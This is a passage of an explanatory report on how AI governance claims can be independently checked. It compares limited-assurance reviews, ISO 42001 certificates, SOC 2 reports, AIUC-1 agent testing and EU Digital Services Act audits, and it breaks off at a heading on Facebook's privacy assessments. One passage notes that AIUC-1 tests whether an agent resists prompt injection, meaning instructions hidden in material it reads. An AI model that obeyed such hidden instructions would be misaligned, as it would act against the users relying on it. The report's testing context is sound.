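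Another obstacle is that the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack training in assurance, and Brown observes that assurance firms often lack the expertise to test AI systems. ISAE 3000 allows the work to be divided, because the organisation that measures the subject matter does not have to be the one responsible for it. A specialist testing company could measure a developer's evaluations against the framework, and an accounting firm could then give assurance on the result. The standard also allows a separate party, such as a regulator or a large customer, to hire the practitioner, which would remove some of the awkwardness of a developer choosing its own reviewer.

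*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for an assurance report that borrows from accounting practice. The researchers tried their method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing resources, and they interviewed experts about it. They found early evidence that the method was usable in both settings and could identify problems specific to each system. These results are encouraging for reviews of individual tools but less informative about frontier developers, whose frameworks cover release decisions and dangerous capabilities, which are not issues for a document tagger.

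### The case of SAP

SAP, the German software company, presents its AI governance close to an assured report, but a reader can't tell whether anyone reviewed it. SAP's *CSRD (Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive)* explains that the company has followed the European Sustainability Reporting Standards since 2024, ahead of a German law that will require it to. SAP lists safeguarding ethical AI use among its social responsibility efforts, along with data protection and privacy. SAP (2026) released its Integrated Report for 2025 in February.

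SAP's external auditor carries out a limited-assurance engagement, but it does not cover everything SAP publishes about sustainability. SAP's *Additional Sustainability Disclosures* page offers downloads that are not part of the Integrated Report, and the company warns there that the engagement excluded the page's content. The auditor could therefore have reviewed one statement about ethical AI on SAP's website but not another. To find out whether a particular passage on AI was reviewed, a reader has to check whether it is among the pages or disclosures covered by the auditor's report.

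Version 3.0 of SAP's Global AI Ethics Policy took effect on 15 June 2026 (SAP, 2026), so assurance on the 2025 report also cannot support a claim that SAP follows the policy now on its website.

SAP chooses its sustainability topics through a double materiality assessment, which covers both how a topic could affect the company's finances and how the company affects people and the environment. A single material impact, risk or opportunity is enough to include the whole topic. SAP repeats the assessment every year, and the latest round added no new topics. SAP uses "material" here to decide which topics to report on, whereas a practitioner writing an assurance conclusion uses it to decide which errors are serious enough to affect that conclusion.

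A passage on AI may receive little assurance even when it is within the scope of the review. Suppose a company writes in its sustainability statement, "We have an AI ethics policy that applies to all our products." The practitioner could read the policy, ask the person in charge how it works, and find nothing wrong, but still not know whether the company had ever turned down a product under the policy. A statement such as "Our ethics committee reviewed all 40 high-risk uses of AI this year" would be more useful, because the practitioner could ask for the 40 files.

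The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that few companies publicly commit to an AI governance framework and that many publish AI strategies without making clear how they put them into practice. Assurance on such a strategy can confirm little more than that the strategy exists.

The practitioner also has to spread a limited budget over the whole statement. Under ISSA 5000, the IAASB's standard for sustainability reports, practitioners choose their procedures partly by judging where a material error is most likely. In a statement full of emissions figures and workforce data, a practitioner could reasonably check a few paragraphs on AI with a single interview. The clean conclusion would cover those paragraphs too, and its wording would not show how little work went into them.

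### What surrounds a clean conclusion

*Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), by staff of the IAASB, the standard-setter, contains eight model reports with invented facts that show how reports under ISSA 5000 should read. They are non-binding guidance for sustainability reports, but they are the best available indication of what an AI company's report might contain.

The first model is a clean limited-assurance report on ABC Company. The practitioner names the year and the pages reviewed, then concludes, as is usual, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the company's report was materially wrong. Several later passages limit what a reader can conclude from this.

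"Other information" means everything in the annual report outside the material being assured, including the chairman's statement. The practitioner reads it and must report any material misstatement they conclude is there, but gives no assurance on it. If an AI developer put its compliance statement in its annual report, a chief executive's letter claiming that the company's models were the safest in the industry would fall into this category. When a company asks for assurance on only some of its disclosures, the rest of the same document is also other information.

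In another passage of the model report, the practitioner tells readers that they reviewed the previous year's information on climate risks but none of the other information from that year. This kind of disclosure would matter if an AI company printed two years of incident counts side by side. A drop from 90 incidents to 40 could be real, or it could come from an error in the earlier figure if nobody outside the company had checked it.

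The practitioner also lists inherent limitations, which are uncertainties that no amount of checking could remove. ABC Company's climate plan relies on assumptions about future events, and its estimates of emissions elsewhere in its supply chain are highly uncertain. An AI developer's forecast of when its models will reach a dangerous capability would need the same kind of warning. The practitioner could check whether the company made the forecast the way it described, but not whether the forecast will be right.

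Finally, the practitioner can add a paragraph drawing attention to something important that the company has disclosed, such as a developer's admission that it broke one of its own rules. The model report's example is serious doubt about whether ABC Company can stay in business. The IAASB says such a paragraph cannot replace a qualified or adverse conclusion, so a practitioner who thinks the company misdescribed the matter has to change the conclusion.

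### Following the rules and giving a fair picture

The model reports use two kinds of criteria, and the difference would matter a great deal for AI. Under compliance criteria, the practitioner considers whether the company followed the listed requirements. Under fair presentation criteria, the company must also disclose any further information readers need to understand the subject, and the practitioner must consider whether the report as a whole gives a fair picture.

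An AI developer's framework would ordinarily serve as compliance criteria. Suppose the framework requires the company to report incidents involving released models, and its worst incident of the year involved a model still in testing. A report that left the incident out would comply with the framework, and the practitioner could give a clean conclusion on it. Under fair presentation criteria, the practitioner would have to consider whether readers could understand the company's safety record without knowing about the incident, and they very likely could not.

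A developer could close much of this gap by committing in its framework to disclose whatever else readers need to understand how it managed its risks during the year. This rule would be vague, and reviewers struggle most with vague rules, so two practitioners might well disagree about a borderline omission. But they would easily identify glaring omissions, which are the ones outsiders care about. Sustainability reporting standards contain a similar rule, so practitioners already have some experience applying one.

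### Adverse conclusions and disclaimers

The models also show how bad news reads. The table adapts their wording to an imaginary AI developer that has published a statement of compliance with its own framework. (The qualified model is a full audit report, so that row is adapted to limited assurance too.)

| Conclusion | How it might read for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Clean | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement was not prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the framework." |
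| Qualified | "Except for the possible effect of the missing evaluation logs, nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. |
| Adverse | "Because of the significance of the three releases made without approval, the statement is not prepared in accordance with the framework." |
| Disclaimer | "We could not obtain enough evidence about the company's release decisions. Accordingly, we do not express a conclusion." |

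The IAASB's model report with an adverse conclusion still includes the standard warning that limited assurance is substantially lower than the assurance an audit would give. The warning means that the review could have missed further problems, so it is not a reason for a company to play down the adverse result.

A disclaimer is shorter than the other reports. The practitioner writes that they "were engaged to conduct" a review, rather than that they "have conducted" one. They also leave out the summary of their work, so readers do not learn which parts of the company they managed to examine. This makes the explanation of what evidence was missing, and why, the most valuable part of the document. For example, "The company could not locate its approval records for March" and "the company declined to provide its approval records" could both lead to a disclaimer, but they would leave very different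 impressions of the company.

The invented company in each model had received a clean limited-assurance conclusion from the same practitioner the year before. The staff probably chose this to keep the examples simple, but it is a reminder that a clean report can quickly go out of date.

### Telling a limited review from a full audit

A careful reader can tell a limited-assurance report from an audit report by the level of assurance in the title and by whether the practitioner gives a "conclusion" (limited review) or an "opinion" (audit). Much of the other text is the same. Both kinds of report have paragraphs on independence, quality management and professional scepticism, and both include the caution that fraud is harder to detect than error, so someone who skims either one will think the practitioner carried out a thorough professional examination. Readers who see only the company's announcement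 that its AI governance was "independently assured" can't tell which kind of report it received.

In a limited review under ISSA 5000, the practitioner assesses the risk of error for each disclosure as a whole, while in an audit they separately assess each way the disclosure could be wrong. If a developer reports 40 safety incidents in a year, a limited reviewer would consider how likely the figure is to be materially wrong and plan some checks. An auditor would consider separately whether the company had left incidents out, counted events that did not qualify, or put some in the wrong year, and would plan work for each. Omitted incidents are the most worrying of these errors for AI, and a limited reviewer could more easily give them too little attention by treating the figure as a single risk.

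The IAASB's staff did not write a full summary of work in any of the model reports, partly because they feared that firms would copy it regardless of the work they had done. Their guidance is that the summary should not be ambiguous, exaggerate the work or imply that the practitioner did a full audit, and that it will usually not describe the whole work plan. This gives firms a lot of discretion over how much detail to include. A practitioner could write, "We made inquiries of management and inspected selected documents", which would fit almost any company and would not let an outsider work out what the practitioner might have missed. An outsider could do so from a more specific summary, such as "We read the release justifications for all four models launched this year, interviewed two of the people who approved them, and checked 60 of 900 incident decisions against the response plan."

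## Certificates and control reports: ISO 42001 and SOC 2

AI developers that have never published a limited-assurance report often display other credentials on their websites. One is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one, according to CEPA, a think tank. Another is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. In both cases outsiders check evidence, sometimes more thoroughly than in a limited-assurance review, but they don't assess whether the developer followed its governance framework.

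### What an ISO 42001 certificate attests

An organisation is certified when an accredited body finds that its management system meets a standard. ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them. The certifier checks whether the organisation has such a system and runs it properly. A certified organisation might have a procedure for assessing a product's effects on the public, someone responsible for that procedure, and a way of correcting it when it fails.

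The company has a lot of freedom over what goes into the system. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them, and records its choices in a statement of applicability. Two companies with the same certificate could therefore be managing very different risks, and one could be much stricter than the other.

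A certification audit can cover a governance framework indirectly. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers (NABCB), reproduces the rules for certifiers. Under those rules, the certifier checks the client against both the standard and the client's own written processes for its management system. If a developer made its framework part of that system, the auditors could treat a skipped step as a failure. But an outsider can't tell from a certificate whether this happened. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its certification "builds on" earlier work that includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not say there that the certifier tested compliance with the policy.

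### How the audit runs

The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors mostly read documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage two. In stage two, they look for evidence that the company does what it has written down. Suppose a developer requires an impact assessment before every product launch. The auditors would read the procedure in stage one, then ask for the assessments of several launched products in stage two and interview the people who wrote them.

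After granting the certificate, the certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years, the first within 12 months. In the third year it carries out a recertification audit, and the cycle starts again. AWS, for example, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. This schedule is an advantage of certification, because a limited-assurance practitioner has no duty to return.

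The products can change considerably between audits. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that in 2026, for the second audit in a row, auditors found nothing wrong with the management system for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Since the first certification, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Microsoft can keep the certificate through such changes because the auditors examine how it manages models, including its security and privacy reviews of outside suppliers.

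A certificate is also a yes-or-no result. A company with minor failings can still get one if the certifier accepts its plan for fixing them, and the certificate need not mention the failings. In a limited-assurance report, a material failing would lead to a qualified or adverse conclusion that readers could see.

### What ISO 42006 requires of the certifier

ISO published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, and several of the additions are stricter than one might expect:

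- The certifier cannot advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and cannot carry out the client's internal audits under any name.
- It cannot outsource the audit to another organisation.
- Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training.
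- The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

An auditor with one year of AI-related work can understand a company's procedures, but probably can't judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good. The certifier can bring in technical experts to advise the auditors, but the experts cannot act as auditors themselves.

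ISO 42006 also requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without the material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This rule is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with less information than an assurance report would. If the certifier decides it can manage without the material, the rules on certificate contents do not require any mention of the gap. An assurance practitioner who lacked important evidence would have to qualify the conclusion or disclaim one.

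The certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company must not imply that the certifier has approved a product. A company can fairly describe its management system as "ISO 42001 certified", but advertising an "ISO 42001 certified model" would break the rules.

### Reading a scope statement

What an ISO 42001 certificate establishes depends heavily on its scope. In its *Certificate of Registration* (2025), the certifier Schellman confirms that Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis and builds AI into its services, operates an AI management system that conforms to ISO 42001. The certificate covers only the system "supporting the Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services", in Snowflake's roles as a producer, developer and provider of AI, and in accordance with version 2025.1 of the statement of applicability.

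The service named in the scope is the first thing to check, because the certificate doesn't cover Snowflake's other AI work. The roles also matter, because a company certified only as a user of AI would not have shown the certifier how it develops models. The version number is the least conspicuous detail but perhaps the most useful, because it identifies the version of the statement of applicability, which lists the controls Snowflake chose. Without that document, a reader knows that Schellman approved a set of controls but not which ones.

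OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a broader scope, in which the company's management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models" in its roles as a producer and provider. It is unclear whether "models" includes experimental models that only staff use, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face. A customer who cares about this should ask for the certificate and the statement of applicability, and then ask OpenAI directly if those documents don't answer the question.

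### SOC 2 reports

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the SOC 2 criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. A company chooses its categories, describes its system and controls, and hires an accountant to examine them and give an opinion with reasonable assurance.

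In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. For example, to test a rule that staff lose access to customer data on the day they leave the company, the accountant would check when access ended for a sample of people who left during the year. If two of 25 kept their access for a week, the accountant would report that, even if the overall opinion stayed clean.

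OpenAI's latest Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity, according to its *Trust Portal*. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, leaving no gap. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope, which include ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers, the Codex coding assistant, and the platform through which developers use OpenAI's models, but not the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI makes the report available to customers who log in, so most outsiders can't read the tests.

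For a business deciding whether to send its files to OpenAI, the SOC 2 report is better evidence than a limited-assurance report on the Frontier Governance Framework would be. It is much less useful to someone worried about catastrophic risk. None of its four categories requires the accountant to consider whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether OpenAI put the model in the right risk tier, or whether anyone assessed the remaining risk before release.

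Governance frameworks usually include protection of model weights, and the access controls covered by a SOC 2 report may help protect those weights as well as customers' data. A customer with access to OpenAI's SOC 2 report could check whether the system description includes the weights. Even if it does, controls that satisfy business customers might not stop a foreign intelligence service.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that September both came after the latest period ended. The report would not cover OpenAI's handling of either event, even if its criteria were relevant.

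### What American accountants can offer on a framework

A SOC 2 report is a form of attestation, a service in which an accountant reports on something another party is responsible for. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB (the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies), allows non-financial subjects such as corporate governance and compliance with laws. American accountants do this work through three main types of engagement.

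Suppose OpenAI claims that, before each of four launches, it documented its reasons for accepting the risk. An examination of that claim would give reasonable assurance, and a review would give limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant would carry out specific checks and report only the results. The accountant might write, "We compared the date on each of the four justifications with the launch date. Three were earlier, and one was two days later."

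Agreed-upon procedures suit vague frameworks better than the other two types, because the accountant doesn't have to decide whether the company complied. Readers get precise facts and can judge the late document for themselves. However, the accountant has not judged whether the checks were the right ones. For example, if the agreed procedure is to compare dates, nobody has to assess whether a justification makes sense.

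A US accounting firm may not be allowed to perform the review. Under an older PCAOB rule, which applied to audits of fiscal years beginning before June 2014, a practitioner should not accept a review of a company's compliance with specified requirements or of the effectiveness of its internal controls over that compliance. The AICPA's current standard for reviews, AT-C 210, probably keeps a similar bar, but a firm should confirm the exact wording before it offers the service. That wording could also change. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the AICPA proposed revisions to AT-C 210 and two related standards in February and had not issued final versions by 22 August.

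It is also debatable whether such a bar would apply to an AI framework. The PCAOB's *AT Section 601* concerns compliance with "laws, regulations, rules, contracts, or grants", and a voluntary policy is not clearly any of these. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a review of compliance with one now closely resembles a review of compliance with the law, and a cautious firm would probably decline to do it.

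If the bar applies, an American firm working under the AICPA's standards could not perform the hypothetical review of OpenAI described earlier. It could instead offer an examination or agreed-upon procedures. It could perhaps also review a narrower claim, such as the number of incidents OpenAI recorded in a year, provided this was not in substance a claim about compliance. The international standard, ISAE 3000, does allow limited assurance on compliance. A developer that wants a modest, affordable check may therefore have to look beyond the obvious American firms, or pay for a full audit of a few commitments.

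### Testing AI agents with AIUC-1

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a newer certificate for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. Unlike ISO 42001 and SOC 2, it requires technical tests of the product. Schellman, which issued Anthropic's and Snowflake's ISO certificates, was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1 and presents it as a complement to ISO 42001.

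The company first decides with the assessors which agents to include, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC then gathers policies, technical documents and evidence of safeguards, identifies gaps, and works with the company to fix them. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Helping the company fix gaps is practical, but ISO 42006 would not let a certifier do this for a client.

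KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agents, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Some tested whether the agent made things up, and others whether it resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. If an agent passed 900 tests that resembled its real work, the sampling formula used earlier for OpenAI's incident log would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That would be useful evidence about ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker keeps looking for a case that fails.

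The tests also apply to one agent as configured at the time. They could reveal a weakness that a reviewer of company records would never find, but not whether executives followed their own rules before releasing the agent's underlying model.

The table compares these products with a limited-assurance report on a developer's compliance with its governance framework. It assumes that each result is favourable.

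| Product | What it lets a reader conclude that the limited-assurance report does not | What the limited-assurance report lets a reader conclude instead |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certificate | The company runs a management system for AI that meets an international standard, within the stated scope, and a certifier checks it every year | A practitioner found no sign of a material breach of specific published commitments |
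| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Controls over areas such as security and privacy were well designed on a given date, with reasonable assurance | The company appears to have kept its safety commitments over a period |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Those controls also worked over a period, with the tests and exceptions listed | The company appears to have made its risk assessments and release decisions as promised |
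| Agreed-upon procedures report | Particular checks gave particular results | A practitioner judged the evidence as a whole and followed up anything suspicious |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent met the standard after technical tests, including simulated attacks | The people responsible for the model appear to have followed the company's rules |

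## Full audits of online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Under Article 37, these services must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year to carry out a full audit of whether they complied. AI governance frameworks call for similar risk management by developers, so these audits give some idea of what a full audit of an AI developer might achieve.

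### The rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audits work. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance on every obligation, and each audit period starts when the last one ended. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. A practitioner reviewing a voluntary AI framework gets only the access the developer agrees to.

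The company picks its own auditor, but it has to check that the firm is independent. A firm that helped design the company's internal controls would be a problem, but one that audits its accounts is acceptable. The company cannot influence the auditor's choice of tests or samples. The auditor must attach its contract with the company to the report.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

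- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company used.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why. The company responds to the auditor's recommendations in a separate implementation report and must publish the results within three months of the audit, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

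### Two audits of X

The audits of the social network X show how much can depend on the auditor. Article 34 requires a platform to assess its systemic risks, including how its recommender systems (which choose the posts each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data affect them. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks.

FTI Consulting carried out X's first audit, published in 2024. The criteria were fairly concrete because the Act lists the factors a platform must consider. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes basic gaps that FTI found in X's treatment of several of these factors, including recommender systems and advertising. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but failed to produce it.

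FTI also objected that X counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving them up added to the risk. FTI reached negative conclusions on both the risk assessment and the safeguards. It gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents for its assessment, because it could not verify that they existed.

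X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It said that the Commission was already investigating it, that the rules were unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. Albert considers this a weak excuse. The excuse is especially weak for the missing assessment, which X said it had and could look for without a ruling from the Commission.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, whose report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The Commission was investigating whether X had breached some obligations, including the risk duties, and BDO gave no conclusion on those. BDO's conclusions therefore don't show whether X had fixed the problems FTI found.

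### Opinions across platforms

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. KPMG performs some of these audits itself, so it is not a neutral observer. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

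These results make compliance look worse than it was, because a single breach can produce a negative overall opinion. Of the auditors' conclusions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative. Some of the negative conclusions may also concern problems that have since been fixed. The Google Play report (Google, 2025), for example, has a category for partial breaches that the company has since remedied.

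The overall opinion can also mislead. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, although KPMG found that none of BDO's conclusions on X's individual obligations was negative. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which allows a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position but received no overall opinion.

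The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. The first three rows of the table concern systemic risks, and the last concerns a much more specific duty.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider factors such as recommender systems | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
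| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what was decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors found far more breaches of the notification rule than of the duty to reduce risk. The likelier explanation is that a late notification is easier to prove, though platforms may be better at protecting children and elections than at sending notifications on time. KPMG attributes the many comments on the risk duties to their broad and subjective interpretation, and thinks auditors need more guidance.

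The DSA also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to users. KPMG counted 13% to 25% of conclusions on these rules as negative in the first round, depending on the provision, and none in the second. Many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight the parameters. No platform had internal controls good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone, so auditors also had to examine compliance directly.

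### Why auditors withhold conclusions

Auditors did not reach a conclusion on some obligations. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, cited insufficient evidence. For Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was that the European Commission was investigating the same obligations.

The European Contact Group, whose members include the audit firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on an obligation under investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on their risk duties.

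The group's argument seems too broad, because auditors never see all the evidence and reasonable assurance has never required them to. FTI reached conclusions about X even while the Commission was investigating. Albert reports that another critic, Daniel Holznagel, doubts the disclaimers have a legal basis, and that the Commission had not formally addressed the issue by December 2025.

The practice leaves readers without an independent view of the companies they have most reason to worry about. The same could happen with AI companies. An auditor who followed it at OpenAI, for example, might decline to reach a conclusion on any commitment involved in California's lawsuit.

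### Who sets the benchmarks

The Act does not define in detail what makes a risk assessment good. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Albert argues that platforms therefore largely set the standards by which auditors judge them. Auditors could fill the gaps with subjective judgments or avoid judging, and most were cautious.

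A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". In at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. They did not name any feature that the company should have assessed. Doing so would have required them to decide what "critical" meant.

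CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, had anticipated the difficulty and suggested that the Commission could limit audits to yes-or-no obligations in the first years. The Commission instead required auditors to cover every obligation, and gave them a list of questions to answer about systemic risks. It also allowed them to comment on a company's benchmarks, using sources such as official guidance and court rulings. But a company that meets a weak benchmark can still receive a "positive with comments" opinion. Readers can at least see some of these benchmarks in the first reports, and the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists them among the few useful disclosures.

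The Commission filled one of the gaps in July 2025 by publishing guidelines on protecting minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines. The article covers the third round of reports, which companies had not finished publishing by 1 December.

Pornhub's latest audit shows that an auditor can reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, disagreed and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was not complying with its duty to protect minors. The repeated finding also shows that an auditor's power is limited, because FTI cannot force Pornhub to introduce age checks.

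### The same obligation in a limited review

The table compares the work a practitioner might do to give only limited assurance on a platform's risk assessment and safeguards with the work the Commission's regulation requires.

| Part of the work | Limited review | Full DSA audit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Check that it covers the risks and factors listed in the Act | Also judge whether the company identified and rated each risk appropriately |
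| Internal controls | Ask the compliance officer how the process works | Test whether the controls are reliable, and examine what the compliance officer and senior management did |
| Algorithms | Read the company's description, and follow up anything suspicious | Analyse the systems, and test them where there is reasonable doubt about compliance |
| Safeguards | Check that the company lists a safeguard for each risk | Compare how the company addressed the risk before and after it introduced the safeguard |

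The difference may be smaller in practice. Albert found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether the company had documented a process, linked its risks to safeguards and kept its paperwork in line with the Act. A limited review could have covered much of this work.

A limited-assurance audit could probably also have found many of the gaps that FTI found at X, by comparing X's risk assessment with the factors in the Act and asking for the missing document. A full audit is much more valuable when the auditor uses the access it brings, for instance to test whether a recommender system still shows harmful videos to teenagers after the platform says it has fixed the problem.

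### Whether the safeguards were adequate

Under the DSA, the auditor has to assess whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so a platform can't comply simply by following weak rules of its own. However, the published reports seldom establish whether safeguards meet that standard. KPMG found that platforms still had trouble linking their safeguards to measurable controls, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether a safeguard worked. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

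In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress real people in photos, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images generated and spread on X at 23,000 or more. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and had classed the spread of such material as "low risk" in one of them. In its 2026 report, X does acknowledge that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, according to Scott and Jahangir, but it mostly treats them as content made elsewhere.

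BDO's audit period ended before the scandal, so its report could not have covered those images. But BDO could have asked why X's risk assessment left out a chatbot that X had built into its service. BDO withheld its conclusion on the risk duties, so the public got no verdict on that omission.

The Commission has judged adequacy itself in some cases. In May 2026 it fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a further finding, still preliminary, that Temu's safeguards against illegal products were too weak. According to that finding, Temu required sellers to provide safety test reports for a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received. It also penalised individual stores rather than the traders behind them,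 so a trader whose store it had closed could keep selling through another.

The Temu case shows what kind of evidence can demonstrate adequacy. An auditor with full access could count how many products had test reports, check a sample, and see whether banned traders came back. Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, so the Commission did not overrule a favourable published opinion.

### ChatGPT's first audit

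No AI chatbot has yet been through one of these audits as a service in its own right, but ChatGPT soon will. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first chatbot with this status, and its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

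The extra duties and the first audit period both begin in January 2027. The auditor has a year from then to complete the report. OpenAI then has three months to publish it, so outsiders may not see the result until spring 2028.

The Commission's regulation already mentions chat functions built on large language models. The auditor should first assess the company's controls and then choose tests based on that assessment. Tests of algorithms can include simulated environments and deliberate attacks, which could produce much better evidence about ChatGPT than interviews and policy documents.

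The audit may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to its search function, and that many questions will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The relevant risks include illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, elections and public security. An auditor could examine whether ChatGPT directs teenagers to dangerous material, but would have no obvious reason to check whether OpenAI's executives followed the Frontier Governance Framework before releasing a model.

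The rules could also change before the first report appears. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December to evaluate the Act and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

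## Facebook's privacy assessments and Cambridge Analytica

The DSA audits are so recent that later events have tested few of their favourable conclusions, but events did test a similar conclusion in an older American case. In April 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked throughout the two years to February. During that period Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed personality profiles of tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. PwC was examining a privacy programme, not an AI framework, but the engagement had a similar structure, with the company describing its own controls and a practitioner testing the description.

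### The 2012 order

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. One charge concerned apps. When someone installed one, its developer could also collect data about that person's friends, including those who had restricted their profiles. Facebook settled, and the FTC's order became final in August 2012.

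The order required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), Facebook also had to obtain an outside assessment within 180 days and then every other year for 20 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) reproduces the assessor's duties, which were to list Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and complexity, and certify that they had worked throughout the period. The order left the method to "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession".

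The FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits" in letters to members of the public. The term probably led people to expect more than the order required.

### What PwC examined

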